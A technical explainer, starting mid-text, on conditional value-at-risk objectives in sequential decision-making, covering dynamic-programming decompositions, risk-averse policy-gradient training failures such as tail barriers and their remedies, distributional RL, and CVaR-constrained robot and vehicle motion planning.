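No deterministic policy that looks only at the current state can reach 60.

### Adding the accumulated loss to the state

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, repaired the recursion with Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula. The lowest static CVaR that any policy can achieve is

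min over t of { t + (1/α) · min over policies of E[(total loss − t)₊] }.

For a fixed t, the inner problem is to minimize an expected value, so an ordinary recursion can solve it once the state contains enough information. The missing information is the remaining allowance, which is t minus the loss so far. (With discounting, the agent also divides the allowance by the discount factor at each step.) The procedure is:

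1. Choose a threshold t and give the agent that allowance.
2. Subtract each loss from the allowance as the episode proceeds.
3. Find the policy, based on the state and the allowance, with the lowest expected loss beyond t.
4. Repeat for other values of t, and keep the one with the lowest value of the formula.

With t = 50 in the last example, an agent that has lost nothing has an allowance of 50. The sure loss of 20 fits within it, while the gamble has an expected excess of 5, so the sure loss is better. An agent that has already lost 50 has no allowance left. The sure loss then adds 20 to the excess and the gamble adds only 10 on average, so the gamble is better. With these choices, the expected excess over all episodes is 0.1 · 10 = 1, and the formula gives 50 + 1/0.1 = 60.

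This also gives static CVaR a time-consistent interpretation. If the designer fixes the budget t instead of α, the agent aims to minimize the expected loss beyond t, and the best plan remains the best at every later step for the remaining budget.

The objective also has two weaknesses. An agent that has used up its allowance counts every further loss equally, so it becomes neutral towards risk. An agent with plenty of allowance left has no reason to avoid small, pointless losses. Bäuerle and Ott give an example in which two policies have the same static CVaR, although one incurs an avoidable loss after a lucky first step. Adding a small weight on the average loss would break such ties.

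### Tracking the risk level instead

Losses can add up to almost anything, so the allowance may range widely. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Their method starts from a correct formula. For returns, whose bad tail is the low end,

The CVaR of a return at level α can be calculated from the CVaRs of the returns from each possible next state s, each taken at its own level. If pₛ is the probability of moving to s, the CVaR at level α is the minimum over ζ of the sum over states of ζₛ · (CVaR at level α·ζₛ/pₛ of the return from s). Here ζ ranges over the probability distributions on next states for which ζₛ is at most pₛ/α.

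Here pₛ is the probability of reaching state s next, and ζₛ is its probability in the worst-case distribution, which can be at most pₛ/α. In the earlier example, the bad state has probability 1 in the worst-case distribution, so its new risk level is 0.1 · 1/0.1 = 1. The precommitted agent makes this adjustment.

Chow and colleagues also used the formula to choose actions, picking the best one for each state and risk level. Researchers widely believed that this would find the best policy if the grid of risk levels was fine enough, and several later methods relied on it, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

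*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a small example at α = 0.5. An agent starts in one of two equally likely states. One pays 10. In the other, the agent can take a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, or decline it and get 0. The worst half of outcomes averages 0 if the agent declines and −14 if it gambles. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the method returns 4.

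The error comes from swapping a maximum and a minimum. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy, and the worst-case distribution then responds to it:

max over policies of { min over ζ of … }.

The method works state by state, so it picks the best action separately for each ζ:

min over ζ of { max over policies of … }.

This lets the agent respond to the worst-case distribution, which can only raise the value. In the example, the worst distribution for the gamble assigns the choice state probability 0.4, and the worst for declining assigns it probability 1, so no single distribution is worst for both. When the agent can respond, the lowest value is 4, which both actions yield when the choice state has probability 0.6. A finer grid would approximate this incorrect value more precisely but would not correct it.

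The two actions tie at that point, so the example shows a wrong value more clearly than a wrong choice. The choice is also wrong if the agent has a third action, a small gamble that pays −5 or 12 with equal probability. Its true CVaR is 2.5, the best of the three. But the method never selects it, because at every risk level either declining or the large gamble looks better. The method still returns a value of 4, along with a policy whose true CVaR is 0 or −14.

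Evaluating a fixed policy is unaffected because, with no actions to choose, the formula contains only the minimum and there is nothing to swap. Hau and colleagues gave a new proof that the formula is exact in this case. They also showed that a similar decomposition works for choosing policies under VaR, because the VaR formula takes a maximum over risk levels, and two maximums can be swapped. Bäuerle and Ott's method also works for a similar reason, since it swaps two minimums.

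*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) added a condition to the result on evaluation. If a policy's actions depend on the risk level, the computed value can be higher than the policy's true CVaR, but never lower.

They also ruled out one of the approach's main attractions, a single policy that is optimal for every starting α. In their version of the example, which also has three actions, the best plans for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all arrive in the same state with a risk level of 0.5. Each plan requires a different action there, so no deterministic policy that sees only the state and the risk level can follow all three.

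### Reformulations from 2026

The allowance avoids this conflict because the expected loss beyond t does not involve α, which affects only the choice of the initial t. If two values of α lead to the same state and allowance, the same action can work for both.

Bäuerle and Ott's version has practical drawbacks, however. The agent receives no cost until the end of the episode, so it is hard to learn which actions caused it. In problems without a fixed end, repeated updates are guaranteed to reach the right answer only if they start from a narrow class of functions. Muni and colleagues proved that among bounded functions, the updates can converge only to the one that is zero everywhere, which can't be used to choose actions.

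They fixed both problems by penalizing the agent at each step by the change in its excess over the threshold. Suppose that t = 50 and the agent loses 30, 40 and then 10. Its total loss is 30, then 70, then 80, so its excess is 0, then 20, then 30, and the penalties are 0, 20 and 10. They add up to 30, the same penalty that the older version applies at the end. With this change, the updates converge from any bounded starting function, and one run covers every initial allowance and so every α. The allowance still has to be rounded to a grid, but here a finer grid does bring the answer closer to the true optimum.

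*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026) uses the same device for episodes of fixed length and extends it to other DRO objectives, including those with KL and chi-square balls. The best policy is deterministic and depends on the past only through the accumulated cost. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) allows more general ways of discounting future rewards, but the policy must then also depend on the time step. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the approach to learning from human ratings, some of which are corrupted.

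### A direct comparison in hedging

In October 2026, Zhang and Godin, in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, trained networks on both objectives for the same task. The seller of a one-year option on four bank stocks trades the stocks daily to offset the possible payout. One network minimized the static CVaR of the total loss. Six others minimized nested CVaR, each with a different loss function for estimating it. Zhang and Godin then tested all of them on 10,000 simulated price paths, and also on options with less time to run. The table gives the static CVaR of the hedging loss at α = 0.05, in dollars, for stocks that start at about 100:

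| Months until the option expires | Static training | Nested training (range of six networks) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.16 | 4.84–5.37 |
| 10 | 4.16 | 4.34–4.84 |
| 8 | 4.22 | 3.93–4.37 |
| 6 | 4.35 | 3.64–3.98 |
| 4 | 4.60 | 3.58–3.81 |
| 2 | 4.63 | 3.58–3.68 |

Static training was better over the full year, the period it was trained for. It also averaged a gain of 0.22, while the nested networks averaged losses of about 1.1. Nested training was better for options with six months or less to run. Zhang and Godin see this as a reason to prefer time-consistent objectives.

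The shorter tests are slightly unfair to the static network, because a seller who cared about two-month options could train one on two-month episodes. The static network's inputs may also have left out relevant information. Zhang and Godin omitted the cash account from the state, reasoning that adding a constant to the losses doesn't change the best action. That is true for nested CVaR, but Bäuerle and Ott showed that under static CVaR the best action can depend on accumulated gains and losses.

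At α = 0.01, the static network lost its advantage even over the full year. Its CVaR was 9.42, while four of the six nested networks scored between 8.77 and 9.27. Zhang and Godin suggest that too few training paths reached such an extreme tail.

### When to choose which

Static CVaR is the better choice when an episode has a clear end, the total loss is the main concern, and the operator can hold the agent to its original plan. For example, it suits a delivery company that wants to limit the average cost of its worst 1% of trips. With static CVaR, the agent's inputs should include its accumulated loss, and the designer should check that the agent behaves acceptably after the allowance runs out.

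Nested CVaR suits cases in which decisions must be defensible at each state considered separately, for instance because a doctor or regulator will review them midway or a new operator may take over. It also suits processes with no natural end. The designer should account for the number of steps when choosing α, since a value that is moderate for one decision can be extreme over a hundred. Learning may also become harder. For a related nested measure, based on the worst of N sampled next states, Ruszczyński and Zhang's bound on the difficulty of learning contains the factor N^(H−1), where H is the number of steps. Even at N = 2, this factor doubles with each added step.

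The value of a nested objective is also a poor guide to the size of the losses. In the hedging study, the networks' estimates of nested CVaR were 6.6 to 8.4 times the static network's CVaR at α = 0.05, and 10 to 19 times at α = 0.01. A designer who trains on nested CVaR should therefore also simulate complete episodes and report the static CVaR of the total loss.

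## Training agents to avoid their worst returns

Agents can learn cautious behavior by trial and error, but training them directly on CVaR often produces an agent that does nothing useful. This training uses only the worst episodes in each batch, so it usually discards the episodes in which the agent happened to try a good strategy.

### The CVaR policy gradient

A policy network gives each possible action a probability. An ordinary policy gradient method runs some episodes, then adjusts the network's parameters θ so that actions from episodes with high returns become more likely. In 2015, Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Shie Mannor adapted this idea to static CVaR. As Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method, one update works like this:

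1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record each return R.
2. Find q, the α-quantile of the returns.
3. Give each episode with a return below q a weight of (R − q)/(αN), and every other episode a weight of zero.
4. For each episode, add up the gradients of the log-probabilities of its actions, and multiply the sum by the weight.
5. Add up the results and move θ a small step in that direction.

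Suppose N = 10, α = 0.3 and the three lowest returns are −40, −20 and −10. The threshold q is −10, so the weights are −10, −3.3 and 0. The update pushes the policy away from the actions in the worst episode, and pushes it a third as strongly away from those in the second-worst. No weight is positive, so an action becomes more likely only when others become less likely.

The method wastes most of its data. With N = 400 and α = 0.05, only the 19 episodes below the threshold affect the update. Greenberg and colleagues proved that drawing every episode directly from the worst fraction α would cut the gradient's variance to at most α times its usual value, but there is normally no direct way to draw only those episodes.

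The other drawback is that a strategy whose returns are always above q gets no reinforcement, however good it is. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

### How an agent misses the safe path

The Guarded Maze illustrates the problem. The agent gets 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32 points. The short path crosses a guarded zone. A guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts a random amount, exponentially distributed with a mean of 32. A longer path avoids the zone.

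The average charge on the short path is 0.2 · 32 = 6.4, so that path has the higher mean return. But the charge exceeds 32 · ln 4 ≈ 44 in 5% of episodes, and in those it averages 44 + 32 = 76, so the long path is much better at α = 0.05.

The agent did find the long path. Early in training, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and about 10% by the long one. As the agent learned to avoid the guard under CVaR training, the long path's share rose as high as 50%. But no long-path episode was ever among the worst 5%, so training never reinforced that path. The agent learned to avoid both the guard and the target, and by the 30th batch, about 90% of episodes ended with the same return of −32.

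Greenberg and colleagues call this flat stretch at the bottom of the distribution a tail barrier. If the lowest fraction β of returns are all equal and β is larger than α, the threshold q normally equals that shared return. Every episode at the barrier then has a weight of R − q = 0. Episodes above the barrier also have zero weight because their returns exceed the threshold. The gradient is therefore zero, and the policy stops changing.

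Training can escape only if a batch happens to contain unusually few episodes at the barrier. With N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, it needs fewer than 20, although the expected number is 100. Greenberg and colleagues bound the probability that this happens at least once in n updates by

n · e^(−2N(β − α)²).

For a million updates, this is 1,000,000 · e^(−32), or about one in 80 million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the share of episodes at the barrier varies less. But the bound doesn't rule out an escape when the barrier is narrow. At β = 0.1, it is far above 1.

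The problem does not arise in earlier convergence proofs because they assume continuous returns, for which exact ties have probability zero. Ties are common when rewards are whole numbers and episodes have a time limit.

### Lowering α gradually and oversampling danger

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first starts training at α = 1 and lowers α steadily to its target over the first 80% of training, so that successful episodes count early on, when the agent still has to discover what works.

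The second part is a sampler that makes dangerous conditions more common. In the maze, it controls how often the guard appears and how much the guard charges on average. After each batch, it moves these settings towards the values seen in the episodes with low returns. A fifth of the episodes always use the original settings, in case different conditions become dangerous as the agent changes.

To correct for the oversampling, each episode gets a weight equal to its probability under the original settings divided by its probability under the new ones. If the sampler raises the guard's frequency from 20% to 50%, an episode with a guard gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and one without gets 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

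The maze needed both parts. With the sampler alone, the agent was as blind to success as before. With the gradual schedule alone, it learned the short path while α was high, and by the time α was low enough to favor the long path, the agent no longer tried it. The table gives the results at α = 0.05:

| Training method | What the agent learned | Mean return | CVaR of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
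| Average-return policy gradient | Short path | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | Avoid both guard and target | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | Long path | 2 | −7 |

Greenberg and colleagues say the sampler keeps the agent cautious while α is still high. But exact weights would cancel the oversampling on average, so the sampler would reduce noise without adding caution. In the experiments, no weight could fall below 1/5, which may have given the most dangerous episodes extra influence.

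In a driving test at α = 0.01, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. The leading car chose a new action every 1.5 seconds, with a 0.2% chance of an emergency brake, so about 4% of episodes contained one. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. Its agent stayed farther back, used the gas and brake less, and avoided the average-return agent's rare collisions. The plain CVaR agent did worse than the average-return agent even on CVaR.

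In the third test, agents allocated servers to user requests, and demand peaked suddenly in about one of every 72 episodes. The average-return agent ran four servers by default and CeSoR's agent ran five, and both added more during a peak. The plain CVaR agent ran eight all the time, and most of this extra capacity was wasted. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 17% lower than the plain CVaR agent's and 44% lower than the average-return agent's. Its mean cost was 33% lower than the plain CVaR agent's and 7% higher than the average-return agent's.

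CeSoR works only where the developer controls the training conditions and, as with any simulator, already knows which ones to vary.

### Three later remedies

Researchers have since looked for ways to use the successful episodes without controlling the environment:

| Remedy | How successful episodes affect training | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture policy (2024) | They help train an average-return policy that forms part of the final one | Cautious and average-return behavior agreeing in most states |
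| Return capping (2025) | Their returns count up to a cap | A suitable minimum for the cap |
| Quantile gradients (2026) | They help train estimates of the return's quantiles | Reasonably accurate quantile estimates |

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that a driver on an empty highway doesn't need to be especially cautious. Their policy chooses actions with probability

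w(s) · (adjustable policy) + (1 − w(s)) · (average-return policy),

where the weight w(s) depends on the state. CVaR training adjusts w and the first policy, while the second learns from all stored episodes. In a version of the maze, w was high only near the start, where the safe and short paths separate.

In two simulated walking tasks, the plain CVaR agent stayed close to its starting point, while the mixture agent learned to walk away from a region with random rewards. On Greenberg and colleagues' driving task, the mixture agent performed nearly as well as CeSoR, even though it had no control over the leading car.

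Return capping comes from the threshold formula for CVaR. For returns, the formula is

CVaR = max over t of { t − (1/α) · E[(t − R)₊] }.

Since t − (t − R)₊ is the smaller of R and t, maximizing the formula for a fixed t is the same as maximizing the mean return after capping every return at t. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Return Capping* that this gives a CVaR-optimal policy if the cap equals the VaR of such a policy.

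The method also turns the capped return into a reward for each step, much as Muni and colleagues do with penalties for exceeding the threshold. Each reward is the change in the capped running total. If the cap is 10 and the original rewards are 6, 7 and −5, the running total is 6, 13 and 8, or 6, 10 and 8 after capping, so the agent receives 6, 4 and −2. The final reward is negative because an agent above the cap still loses reward if its total drops below it.

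The right cap is unknown in advance, so the algorithm gradually moves it towards the VaR of recent batches. If the cap fell to the level of a tail barrier, all returns would again look the same. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the cap, usually a little above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

They tested the method in a harder version of the Guarded Maze, where wandering costs up to 161 points. They also built a stronger baseline by applying the CVaR rule to PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The table shows how many of six training runs ended with each behavior:

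| Method | Long path | Short path | Never reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR with PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture agent failed on a moon-landing task in which landing on the right earned a random bonus with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 100. The worst fifth of these bonuses average about −70, so a CVaR agent at α = 0.2 should land on the left. The mixture agent learned to maximize the mean instead, because its two component policies called for opposite behavior. An agent trained with return capping learned to land on the left, but only when its minimum cap came from an agent that had first been trained for 400,000 steps to maximize average return.

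The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. In the mazes, setting the minimum cap to the theoretically correct value worked worse than setting it lower. With the higher cap, the agent settled on the short path before discovering the long one. Path length made no difference at first under the lower cap, so the agent kept exploring.

In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) maximize a weighted sum of CVaR in its usual form and CVaR written as the average of all the return's quantiles below α. The two forms are equal, so the objective is unchanged, but the second gives another way to estimate the gradient. As Hau and colleagues showed, quantiles have a valid recursion for choosing policies, so a network can learn from every step of every episode.

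In tests on a maze, the moon lander and a balancing task, averaged over ten runs, only this method consistently learned the risk-averse behavior and achieved high returns. Return capping achieved high returns but did not take the long path in every run of the maze. The comparison may underrate return capping, because Luo and Delage used the theoretically correct cap in the maze, and Mead and colleagues found that this setting works badly in mazes. The batches also had only 20 episodes, so at α = 0.1 at most two episodes per batch could influence the plain CVaR method.

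Whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point is still an open question. Luo and Delage therefore reduce the updates' weight over time, so that training ends as ordinary CVaR training.

Most of these benchmarks place the danger in a fixed region that gives random rewards on every visit. An agent encounters this region thousands of times and only has to learn to avoid it. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can avoid disasters that occur once in 100,000 episodes.

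### Learning the whole return distribution

Standard value-based methods predict each action's mean return. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole distribution of returns, so an agent can compare actions by their lower tails.

Will Dabney and colleagues introduced two common designs in 2018. A quantile network outputs a fixed list of quantiles for each action. An implicit quantile network takes the quantile level as an extra input, so it can estimate any quantile. With 20 evenly spaced quantiles, CVaR at α = 0.1 is approximately the mean of the lowest two.

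Both kinds of network learn from an asymmetric penalty. For the 10% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for a guess one point too high and 0.1 for a guess one point too low, so the average penalty is lowest when 10% of returns fall below the guess. The network can learn before an episode ends by using the latest reward plus its predictions for the next state as a training target.

Learning the distribution of returns doesn't prevent blindness to success. Greenberg and colleagues trained a quantile network in the Guarded Maze and had it choose actions by CVaR during both training and testing. It ended with a return of −32, the same as the CVaR policy gradient. When they trained the network to maximize the mean and used CVaR only to choose actions during testing, its CVaR was −39. In that case, the network predicted returns as if the agent would choose its later actions to maximize the mean, but the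 agent chose them by CVaR.

### Why the best CVaR at each state is not enough

Many distributional agents choose the action with the highest CVaR in every state. According to Muni and colleagues, Shiau Hong Lim and Ilyas Malik showed in 2022 that the resulting policy may be optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

For example, suppose that an agent can accept a sure loss of 20 or take a risky route. On the risky route, two independent faults, each with a probability of 10%, must both occur before anything bad happens. If they do, the agent faces the same choice as in the earlier example, between a sure loss of 50 and a 40% chance of losing 100. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the loss is:

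| Policy | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss of 20 at the start | 20 | 20 |
| Risky route, then sure loss of 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Risky route, then gamble | 4 | 100 |

After both faults, the gamble has a CVaR of 100, so the agent plans to take the sure loss of 50. With that plan, the risky route has a CVaR of 5 at the start, which is better than 20, so the agent follows the middle policy, which is not the best in either column. At the start it evaluates the whole remaining distribution, as in static CVaR, but after the faults it applies a fresh α = 0.1, as in nested CVaR.

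Lim and Malik's correction uses the remaining allowance, which the best static policy may need to know. According to Luo and colleagues, the agent tracks this allowance and chooses the action whose return falls short of it by the least on average. In the example, an agent with no allowance left would correctly choose the gamble, because its average loss is 40 and the alternative's is 50.

Luo and colleagues note that the best CVaR policy, if it exists and is unique, is a fixed point of this method, but that little is known about how the method behaves before reaching it. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) also objects that Lim and Malik did not prove convergence, and that their threshold relies on a learned distribution that may be wrong. In Luo and colleagues' moon-landing test at α = 0.1, neither the original rule nor the corrected one learned a reasonable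 policy.

In *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024) calculate how a change in θ would alter the whole distribution of an episode's cost, then use that to calculate the gradient of static CVaR, instead of choosing actions state by state. On a grid of nine squares with a cliff, their method needed about a quarter as many episodes as a method based on sampled gradients, although it took slightly more computing time. They proved that their method reaches a stationary point, but a policy stuck at a tail barrier is also at a stationary point, so the proof doesn't rule out getting stuck there. Their policies also depend only on the current state, so they can miss the best static CVaR.

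### Exploring cautiously enough

A cautious agent can also miss good strategies by giving up on unfamiliar actions too soon. If such an action goes badly once, the agent's estimate of its worst returns will be very low, and the agent may never try it again.

*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) counters this by making rarely tried actions look better. The method moves a share c/√n of the probability from the bottom of an action's predicted return distribution to the highest possible return, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state and c is a constant. The share shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. With c = 0.5, it is 10% after 25 tries and 1% after 2,500.

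They tested the method at α = 0.25 on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent chose insulin doses after meals. They tuned it on one simulated patient and tested it on three others. The table gives the share of episodes during learning in which blood sugar became dangerously high or low:

| Simulated patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
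| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

The optimistic agent had fewer bad episodes because it learned a good policy sooner, not because it explored more carefully. Keramati and colleagues recommend the method for settings where some outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. Where a single failure is unacceptable, an agent that deliberately tries unfamiliar actions should be trained in a simulator. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that the method can produce a suboptimal policy because it chooses the action with the best CVaR in each state.

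### Signs of a stalled or over-cautious agent

The clearest sign of a stall is that many episodes have exactly the same low return. A developer can check for this by counting the returns in each batch that are strictly below the threshold q. In the Guarded Maze, this number fell to zero after about ten of the 250 updates, so almost all of the remaining training was useless. A small gradient can also be a sign of a stall, but a well-trained agent can have one too.

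The developer can tell the two apart by comparing the strategies in the full batch with those in the tail. If half of the episodes reach the target safely but none of them affects the update, training is discarding a better strategy.

An over-cautious agent may score no better than one that does nothing. Mead and colleagues found this in a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. At α = 0.2, an agent trained with the CVaR policy gradient learned to bet nothing, which gave it a CVaR of about zero. Betting an eighth of its tokens each time would have earned it about 1.2 tokens on average in the worst fifth of games.

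It also helps to compare the agent's CVaR with that of an agent trained on the average return. If the average-return agent has the better CVaR, as in the driving test, CVaR training has clearly failed. If the CVaR-trained agent does better, that is weaker evidence that the training worked, since the stalled agent in the Guarded Maze had a CVaR of −32 and the average-return agent had −63.

A single successful run can be luck. In a route-planning task, CVaR training with PPO performed about as well as return capping in six of eight runs, but in the other two the agent never learned to reach its destination. Mead and colleagues left those two runs out of their main plot and showed them in an appendix. With them included, CVaR training with PPO had much worse mean performance than the other methods.

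## Limiting tail risk in robots and automated driving

A robot has to reach its destination as well as avoid accidents, so engineers often use CVaR as a limit instead of as the quantity to minimize:

minimize the expected travel cost, subject to CVaR(safety cost) ≤ δ.

The travel cost might be time, energy or deviation from a planned route, and the safety cost might be how far the robot enters an obstacle. The designer chooses δ, the largest acceptable tail risk. The robot can take the plan with the lowest travel cost among those that meet this limit, because it gains nothing from reducing the risk further.

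### Limiting severity as well as probability

The usual alternative to a CVaR constraint is a chance constraint, which requires the probability of a collision to be at most α. This is a limit on VaR, and it doesn't depend on how bad the collision is. Suppose two plans each have a 4% chance of entering an obstacle, one by 5 cm and the other by 2 m. Both satisfy a 5% chance constraint. At α = 0.05, CVaR averages the penetration depth over the worst 5% of outcomes, which are the 4% with a collision and another 1% without one. It is therefore 0.04 · 5/0.05 = 4 cm for the first plan and 0.04 · 200/0.05 = 160 cm for the second. A CVaR limit of 10 cm allows the first plan and rejects the second.

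A limit on the CVaR of depth can still allow frequent collisions, because a plan that enters the obstacle by 4 cm every time also has a CVaR of 4 cm. Designers can prevent this by measuring clearance, which is the distance to the obstacle and is negative inside it, and requiring the worst 5% of clearances to have a positive mean. Those clearances then can't all be negative, so the probability of a collision is below 5%. If the two earlier plans have a clearance of 1 m whenever they miss the obstacle, their worst 5% of clearances average 16 cm and −140 cm, so only the first plan passes.

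A CVaR limit of this kind is stricter than the chance constraint and often easier to solve because it preserves convexity. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) uses it for both reasons in controlling vehicles near pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

### Which risk measures make sense for a robot

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) make the general case for measures like CVaR. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause. A deposit equal to the average cost would not account for rare accidents. Preparing for the worst case is too conservative, since a car that had to rule out every possible crash could never be driven.

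They propose six axioms for setting the deposit. Four are the axioms of coherence. For robots, subadditivity means that running two robots together needs no larger deposit than running them separately, since one may do well when the other fails. The other two axioms are:

- Comonotone additivity: if two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks.
- Law invariance: two tasks with the same distribution of costs have the same risk.

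The only measures that satisfy all six are the mean, the worst case, CVaR at any α, and weighted averages of CVaRs at different values of α.

Two examples show how popular alternatives fail. In the first, one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely situations, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same situations. The first controller is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimizes this sum picks the wrong controller. In the second example, a robot that minimizes VaR at α = 0.3 lets a cost with a 20% chance of occurring rise from 3 to 10 billion in order to lower a more likely cost from 2 to 1.99.

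The argument is weaker for some tasks. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity mean much in low-level control. For instance, a humanoid robot that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target can't do the two separately. They also accept that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events. Their interpretation requires all costs to be in money, so someone has to put a price on an injury.

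### Planning a second ahead

A moving robot can't compute its whole trip in advance, because the obstacles move too. A receding-horizon planner, also known as model predictive control, plans a short distance ahead, takes one step and plans again. Hakobyan and Yang (2020), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Collision Avoidance Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, simulated such a planner for a car passing two randomly moving obstacles at 5 m/s. It starts with a reference route around the obstacles' initial positions. Every 0.05 seconds, it does the following:

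1. Take ten sampled movements of each obstacle for each of the next 20 time steps, which cover one second.
2. For a candidate trajectory, compute the penetration depth in each sample. This is the shortest distance the car would have to move to leave the obstacle, or zero if it is already outside.
3. Replace the CVaR limit with t + (1/α) · (average of (depth − t)₊) ≤ δ, and let the solver choose t. If any t satisfies this inequality, the CVaR is also within the limit, because CVaR is the lowest value of the left side.
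4. Find the steering commands that stay closest to the reference route with the least effort while meeting every limit.
5. Carry out only the first command, observe the new positions, and return to step 1.

Hakobyan and Yang set α to 0.05 and δ to 0.02, or 2 cm. With ten samples, the estimated CVaR is the largest of the ten depths, and the planner accounts only for the obstacle positions in the samples. In the simulation, the planner broke the safety limit at step 24 of 80, which ended the run.

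Their robust planner enforces the limit for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the ten samples. The true CVaR at the worst time step stayed within 2 cm in 26% of trials with a radius of 0.0005, 49% with 0.001 and 100% with 0.00125.

The jump above 0.001 occurs because a Wasserstein ball can raise CVaR by at most its radius divided by α. At a radius of 0.001, this maximum is 0.001/0.05 = 0.02, which equals the allowed limit. At or below this radius, any trajectory that avoids all ten sampled positions passes, so the ball may add little protection. Above it, the car must also keep some distance from unsampled positions that the obstacle could reach. The constraint in *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026), a control method for automated driving, similarly adds a robustness parameter divided by α to the CVaR, so halving α doubles this margin.

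The extra safety made the driving less efficient. As the radius grew from 0.0005 to 0.002, the penalty for steering and deviating from the route rose from 642 to 943. Computing time was the larger obstacle, since a desktop computer needed 114 to 227 seconds to plan four seconds of driving. Later methods are much faster. The controller in *Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) samples many possible action sequences and updates up to 80 times per second. In simulations and experiments, its lap times were similar to the ordinary version's, and it had significantly fewer collisions.

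These planners also apply α to each time step, not to the whole trip. A car with an independent 5% chance of a collision at each of 80 steps would crash in about 98% of runs. The actual risk is close to zero at most steps, so a real trip is much safer, but the per-step limit doesn't guarantee this.

### When no plan meets the limit

In *RADIUS*, Adu, Liu and colleagues point out that a planner can become overly conservative if it avoids every place an obstacle might be. In heavy traffic, those places may cover the entire road. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey, describes tail-risk planners as less conservative than such worst-case methods. But a limit on tail risk can also leave a planner with no acceptable plan, especially when α is small or the predictions are uncertain. The vehicle then needs a fallback, and stopping is not always safe, for instance in a highway lane.

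One solution, proposed in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), is to replace the fixed limit with an adjustable one, CVaR ≤ ν, where ν is the amount of risk the controller allows at that moment. This keeps the vehicle moving, but the safety guarantee weakens as ν grows.

The other approach is to prove that the robot won't be left without a plan. Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick (2022) designed a planner for moving obstacles that tightens its limits in advance to allow for disturbances. They proved that if the planner has an acceptable plan now, it will have one at the next step, and that it completes the task in finite time. The proof covers discrete distributions, so an obstacle whose motion falls outside the modeled distribution can still leave the robot without a plan.

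### Field tests underground

The best-documented hardware tests are of STEP, a planning system for robots in caves, mines and other rough terrain. The paper *STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes the system's use in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots explored unknown underground courses.

STEP divides the ground into cells and uses laser scans to estimate several dangers in each, including collisions, steps, slopes, slippery surfaces and sudden drops. It combines them into one cost, which it assumes to be normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. CVaR then has a simple formula, μ + kσ, where k depends only on α. For a cell with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.2, the results are:

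| Tail fraction α | k | CVaR of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.55 |

STEP's maps mark cells with a CVaR above 0.5 as risky, so this cell becomes risky only at α = 0.1. As the robot gets closer, its measurements improve and σ falls. At σ = 0.05, the cell's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.29, so the robot may cross it.

Assuming a normal distribution makes the calculation fast but removes CVaR's main advantage over a chance constraint. CVaR at α = 0.05 is then μ + 2.06σ, which is also the VaR at about 2%, so limiting one is equivalent to limiting the other. Neither accounts for an unusually heavy tail.

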